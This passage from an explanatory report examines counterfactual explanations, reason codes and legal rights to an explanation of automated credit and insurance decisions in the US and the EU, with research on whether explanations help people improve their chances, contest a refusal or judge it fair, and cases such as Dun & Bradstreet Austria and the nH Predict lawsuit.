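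Users don't necessarily want the smallest change either. Keane and colleagues describe studies by Förster and others in which people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features much higher than those that changed one. A 2024 study by Tominaga and colleagues, also summarised in *Designing User-Centric Metrics*, found that counterfactuals chosen to stay close to the person's data and change few features often didn't match people's preferences. Both results are evidence against using distance from the person's data to measure how good the advice is.

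### Do they help people choose what to do?

The most relevant experiments are in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). Participants played career counsellors for students who had been turned down for an internship. They read the rejection letter, then chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The software that wrote the explanation did not have the course timetable. The courses it recommended fitted the timetable well in some cases and would have delayed the student in others.

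The first experiment compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which list the features that most influenced the decision, like the reasons given for a credit refusal. Students were accepted about equally often with either. But when the timetable conflicted with the recommended courses, students whose counsellors saw counterfactuals got in later. Most of these counsellors concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often also considered how soon the student would get in. The counterfactuals' specific instructions seem to have discouraged counsellors from looking for a better route.

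In a second experiment, adding the size of each feature's influence to the reason codes brought no significant improvement. In a third, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but when the timetable conflicted, the acceptances still came later than with reason codes. Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, even though they often did as well or better with them.

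Despite these results, ordinary refusal letters may not help applicants. Reason codes can only help if acting on them can get someone approved, and Cheon and colleagues found that they often name features for which no change would lead to approval. The internship experiments suggest that a letter should give several feasible options and enough information for people to adapt them. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes an earlier tool, GAM Coach, that let people adjust their own plans. Users liked the control but were sometimes confused by plans that seemed to make no sense.

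### No study of real applicants

The counsellors were planning for invented students and would not have to take the courses themselves, whereas a refused borrower has to find the money, keep to the plan for months and risk another refusal. No field study appears to have followed real applicants to see whether counterfactual advice led them to change something, reapply and get approved.

There may be few lenders offering recourse for researchers to study. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports that its researchers knew of no public dataset of real recourse, and that even the standard example, a bank telling applicants how to get a loan, doesn't seem to exist outside the literature. The nearest equivalent they found was the list of reason codes that US lenders use. One code is for having too many bank cards with high balances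 compared with their credit limits, but it doesn't specify how many is too many or how far the balances would have to fall.

A lender could run the missing study by randomly sending some refused applicants its usual letter and others a list of feasible options with a one-year guarantee. It would need to record how many people in each group reapplied, how many it approved, and how much following the advice cost them. It would also have to wait to see who repaid, because advice to merge loans could raise both approvals and defaults.

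## What the law requires people to be told, and whether it helps them contest a decision

An applicant who follows a lender's advice on how to get approved accepts the lender's rule and data, so someone who suspects that either is wrong needs a different kind of reason. The law entitles affected people to some of these reasons, though rarely to all of them in one document.

### One refusal and three uses for the reasons

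Suppose the lender in the miniature problem, which approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000, refuses a 64-year-old American. The applicant has savings of 70,000, but the lender missed an account and recorded only 20,000.

| What the applicant wants to do | Information needed | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| Correct false data | The figure on record, its source and how to change it | The bank recorded 20,000 instead of 70,000 |
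| Expose an unlawful ground | The part that age played, and results for other age groups | The model approved 40 of 90 past applicants under 60 and none of the 70 who were older |
| Improve their chances | Changes they can make, and whether these would be enough | No change would work |

If a refusal letter gave only "savings" as the reason, the applicant might send in a bank statement. The bank would then correct the figure, rerun the model and refuse the loan again. A list of changes the applicant could feasibly make would be no better for contesting the refusal, because it would leave out age, sex and ethnicity, the grounds that discrimination law most often restricts.

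The applicant also needs to know how age affected the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a statistically sound scoring system use age but forbids counting it against anyone 62 or older. The miniature model breaks this rule for a 64-year-old, though the same refusal might be lawful for a 61-year-old.

### Refusal letters in the United States

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, Regulation B requires it to give the specific, principal reasons or to tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't merely state that the applicant failed to reach the required score or to meet the lender's internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender must disclose the factors it actually used, even if an applicant wouldn't see how they relate to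 repayment. The bank in the example would therefore have to name age as a factor.

However, the commentary doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The single word "savings" can be enough, without the recorded figure or the amount the model required. The commentary also says the lender may pick the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Like SHAP, both methods compare the applicant with a reference group, and neither shows what would have led to an approval.

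Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct false data. If a lender relied on a credit report, it has to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency must usually investigate within 30 days. This procedure doesn't help if the mistake is in the bank's own records, as it is in the example. Neither law entitles the applicant to have somebody at the bank reconsider the application.

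In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In one, it told lenders that they can't excuse breaking the rules by saying a model is too complicated to explain. In the other, it warned them not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if the real reason isn't on it.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the bureau also decided not to enforce or rely on the documents. The National Consumer Law Center, in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that the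 bureau doesn't dispute the content of any of them in the notice.

The withdrawal does not change lenders' duties, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models. A lender that uses a neural network must still give its real reasons. But lenders now have less official guidance on how to do so, and perhaps less fear of enforcement.

### Data protection law in Europe

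The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union more information than US law does, and a right to contest some decisions. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

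For these automated decisions, Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how the firm had reached her score, the firm said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

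An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The firm supplied nothing more, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. The court's expert thought she needed at least four things:

- the personal data the firm had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the firm had given her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

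To let her check that this information was true, the expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice took a different view, holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculations did not excuse the firm from explaining them.

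People may still be able to obtain the formula, but the formula alone is not an explanation. The Court reasoned that people need the information mainly to express their view of a decision and to contest it, which they can't do without understanding why the organisation made it.

The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful to the method used, so a plausible rationale from a language model with no access to the scoring model would not be enough. The Court added that the firm would have to explain any difference between its real assessment and the favourable one it had sent her.

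The Court suggested that a national court might accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the 64-year-old, such an explanation would reveal the unlawful ground if the lender varied age as well as savings. If the lender varied only what the applicant could change, it would find no change that led to approval and might never mention age.

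Companies often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. It also found that an Austrian law generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. CK might still never see the formula, but an official who saw it could check whether the company's explanation was true.

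The main gap in these rules is that Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The Court narrowed the gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if a lender draws strongly on it. But the article doesn't cover a decision by a loan officer who really weighs a model's score against other evidence. The rules may also change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were not yet law in August 2026.

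### A right that is waiting for the systems it covers

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions that people make with a model's help. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

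Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide who gets public benefits, set prices for life and health insurance, or sort emergency patients by urgency. Most AI medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 wouldn't normally help a patient whose X-ray a model had misread. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists further exclusions, including systems that help run critical infrastructure and cases for which EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. Article 86 most clearly adds protection for people refused by an official or loan officer who relied partly on a model.

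A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made it less clear when people can use the right. An unofficial copy of *Article 113* gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, and this date applies to Article 86. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the wording of Article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk.

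According to a Council of the European Union document on the original proposal, no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, although duties elsewhere in the Act, such as Article 86, may already apply. Someone refused a loan in October 2026 therefore formally has a right to an explanation under Article 86 but probably can't use it, because that right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

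Some people may have to wait longer for a right to an explanation. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, the Omnibus also provides that the Act covers operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that "operator" includes organisations that only use a system. Read literally, the provision could let a bank still use an old scoring model in 2028 without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, the Omnibus sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

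| | US refusal letter | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit refusals, with or without a model | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems |
| Reasons owed | Specific principal reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
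| Access to data | Credit reports, under a separate law | A copy of one's personal data, for any kind of decision | None |
| Human review | None | Yes, if the organisation relied on a contract or consent | None |
| Position in October 2026 | In force | In force | In force, but probably covers no systems until December 2027 |

The AI Act allows people to complain to a supervisory authority if they believe someone has broken it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision and should lead to a route for complaints.

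### Do explanations make a refusal seem fair?

Researchers have mostly studied how fair people think an explained decision is, which is easier to measure than whether anyone managed to overturn it. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments with invented decisions such as loan refusals and insurance quotes. They compared four styles of explanation:

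- how much each input influenced the decision
- which changes to the inputs would have altered it
- a similar past case
- how people in the same demographic groups had fared

The style of explanation affected how just people thought the decisions were, mainly when they could compare several styles. When each person saw only one style, differences between the invented decisions hid any effect of the explanation. Binns and colleagues conclude that there may be no best style. The experiments that showed each person one style are closer to real life, because a real applicant receives one letter about one decision.

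Participants also raised objections that no explanation could resolve. Some found it undignified to be judged by a statistic, or unfair to be judged by how other people had behaved. An applicant with this objection wants someone to consider their circumstances, and a clearer explanation of the statistic may only confirm that they were judged in the way they object to.

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing whether people can spot an unlawful ground. More than 160 people recruited online judged the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Different styles of explanation exposed different problems, so one that helps someone notice unfairness in a single case may not be the best for noticing that the whole model is unfair. This supports giving the 64-year-old both the reasons for the refusal and the approval rates for each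 age group.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested how explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a loan decision affected 267 people's views of its fairness. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. People therefore distinguished between being told the reasons for a decision and being able to contest it. However, the loans were imaginary, and nobody went through an appeal.

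### Empty and misleading reasons

A refusal can seem fair even if it isn't. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. Some requests came with a real reason (being in a rush), some with no reason, and some with an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
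| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for the small request, but no better than giving no reason for the larger one. A refused loan or treatment matters far more than a wait at a photocopier, so people may read the reasons for it more critically.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. Empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to real ones. The study could easily have missed a difference with so few people, and it tested food recommendations, which are quite different from refusals.

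Misleading explanations are a greater threat to someone looking for an unlawful ground. For *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's predictions but replaced race and gender with features correlated with them. People with legal training were much more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations than when they saw ones that included race and gender. They had the expertise to object to the use of race and gender but couldn't discover it from the misleading explanations.

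Judging explanations by how readily people accept a decision would therefore reward the misleading version. A better test would include some wrong or unlawful decisions and count how many of them people challenge, much as trials with clinicians count how many wrong predictions the clinicians reject. It would also count challenges to sound decisions, because an explanation that made everyone appeal would not help people tell sound decisions from faulty ones.

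### Patients refused cover with an algorithm's help

In 2019, an algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, according to *Denied by AI* (2023), an investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for the health news site STAT. Her medical notes recorded that she was in extreme pain and couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her thousands of dollars. In the meantime, she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

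Walter had a Medicare Advantage plan, a type of private insurance that the US government funds for older people. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, faces a lawsuit over a similar use of an algorithm called nH Predict. The families of two patients who died filed the case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in November 2023. The table separates what they allege from what a judge or an official inquiry has found.

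| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Walter's insurer had only speculative grounds for ending her cover | A judge's finding |
| UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 | A finding by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, from the company's records |
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement | An allegation, which the company denies |
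| More than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, so the algorithm is usually wrong | An allegation |

The Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report found that refusals rose while the company was automating more of its reviews, but it did not establish that nH Predict caused the rise. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed the families to pursue two claims based on their insurance contracts and dismissed the others. The judge did not decide whether the two remaining claims were true.

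The families base their allegation about errors on the high success rate of appeals, but they also claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If that is right, those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so their success rate can't show how often the algorithm was wrong about everyone else. Such rare appeals also can't be correcting many mistakes.

### Is a better explanation enough?

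Broader figures show where appeals fail. The health research organisation KFF analysed government data on requests for advance approval of treatment in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025). Insurers refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. The share of all refusals that an appeal reversed was therefore

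$$0.117\times 0.817\approx 0.096$$

If better letters made every appeal successful but didn't lead to more appeals, the share of refusals reversed on appeal would rise only from 9.6% to 11.7%. If twice as many people appealed and succeeded at the same rate, it would rise to about 19%, though the extra cases might well be weaker. An explanation could encourage people to appeal by showing them that they have a case, or discourage them by making a wrong refusal sound reasonable. The figures include refusals made without any algorithm, and some reversals may have happened only because a doctor sent in a missing document.

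*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examined how people followed up and contested decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in US cities. These people needed more than reasons, because they faced serious barriers to using their formal rights and often depended on lawyers or charity workers to get past them. The study was about public services rather than explanation methods, but a refused applicant who can't work out where to send an objection, or can't take time off to pursue it, won't gain much from a more accurate list of the features behind the decision.

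People who help with an appeal may also need records that would be useless to the person appealing. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho challenged a formula the state used to set care budgets for people with disabilities. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Once the lawyers had it, experts found serious faults in the data behind it, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's way of setting budgets violated the right to due process. A formula may not be an explanation, as the Court of Justice held, but experts may need it to prove that a decision was arbitrary.

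Finally, someone has to be able to change the outcome. A reviewer who sees the model's refusal before the evidence may follow it, as clinicians in the trials often followed wrong predictions. The judge in Walter's case could read her medical notes, reach an independent conclusion and order the insurer to pay. CK won her first ruling in 2019, but the authority that could have enforced it decided not to, so she still had no proper explanation when the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later.

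Explanations help most when a decision rests on a simple factual error. If a letter stated that the bank had recorded savings of 20,000, the 64-year-old could send a statement showing the correct amount, and a clerk could correct the record the same day. The clerk probably couldn't override the age rule, however clearly the letter explained it. To challenge that rule, the applicant would have to go to a regulator, a court or a manager with authority over the model, and would need the bank's approval rates by age as proof.
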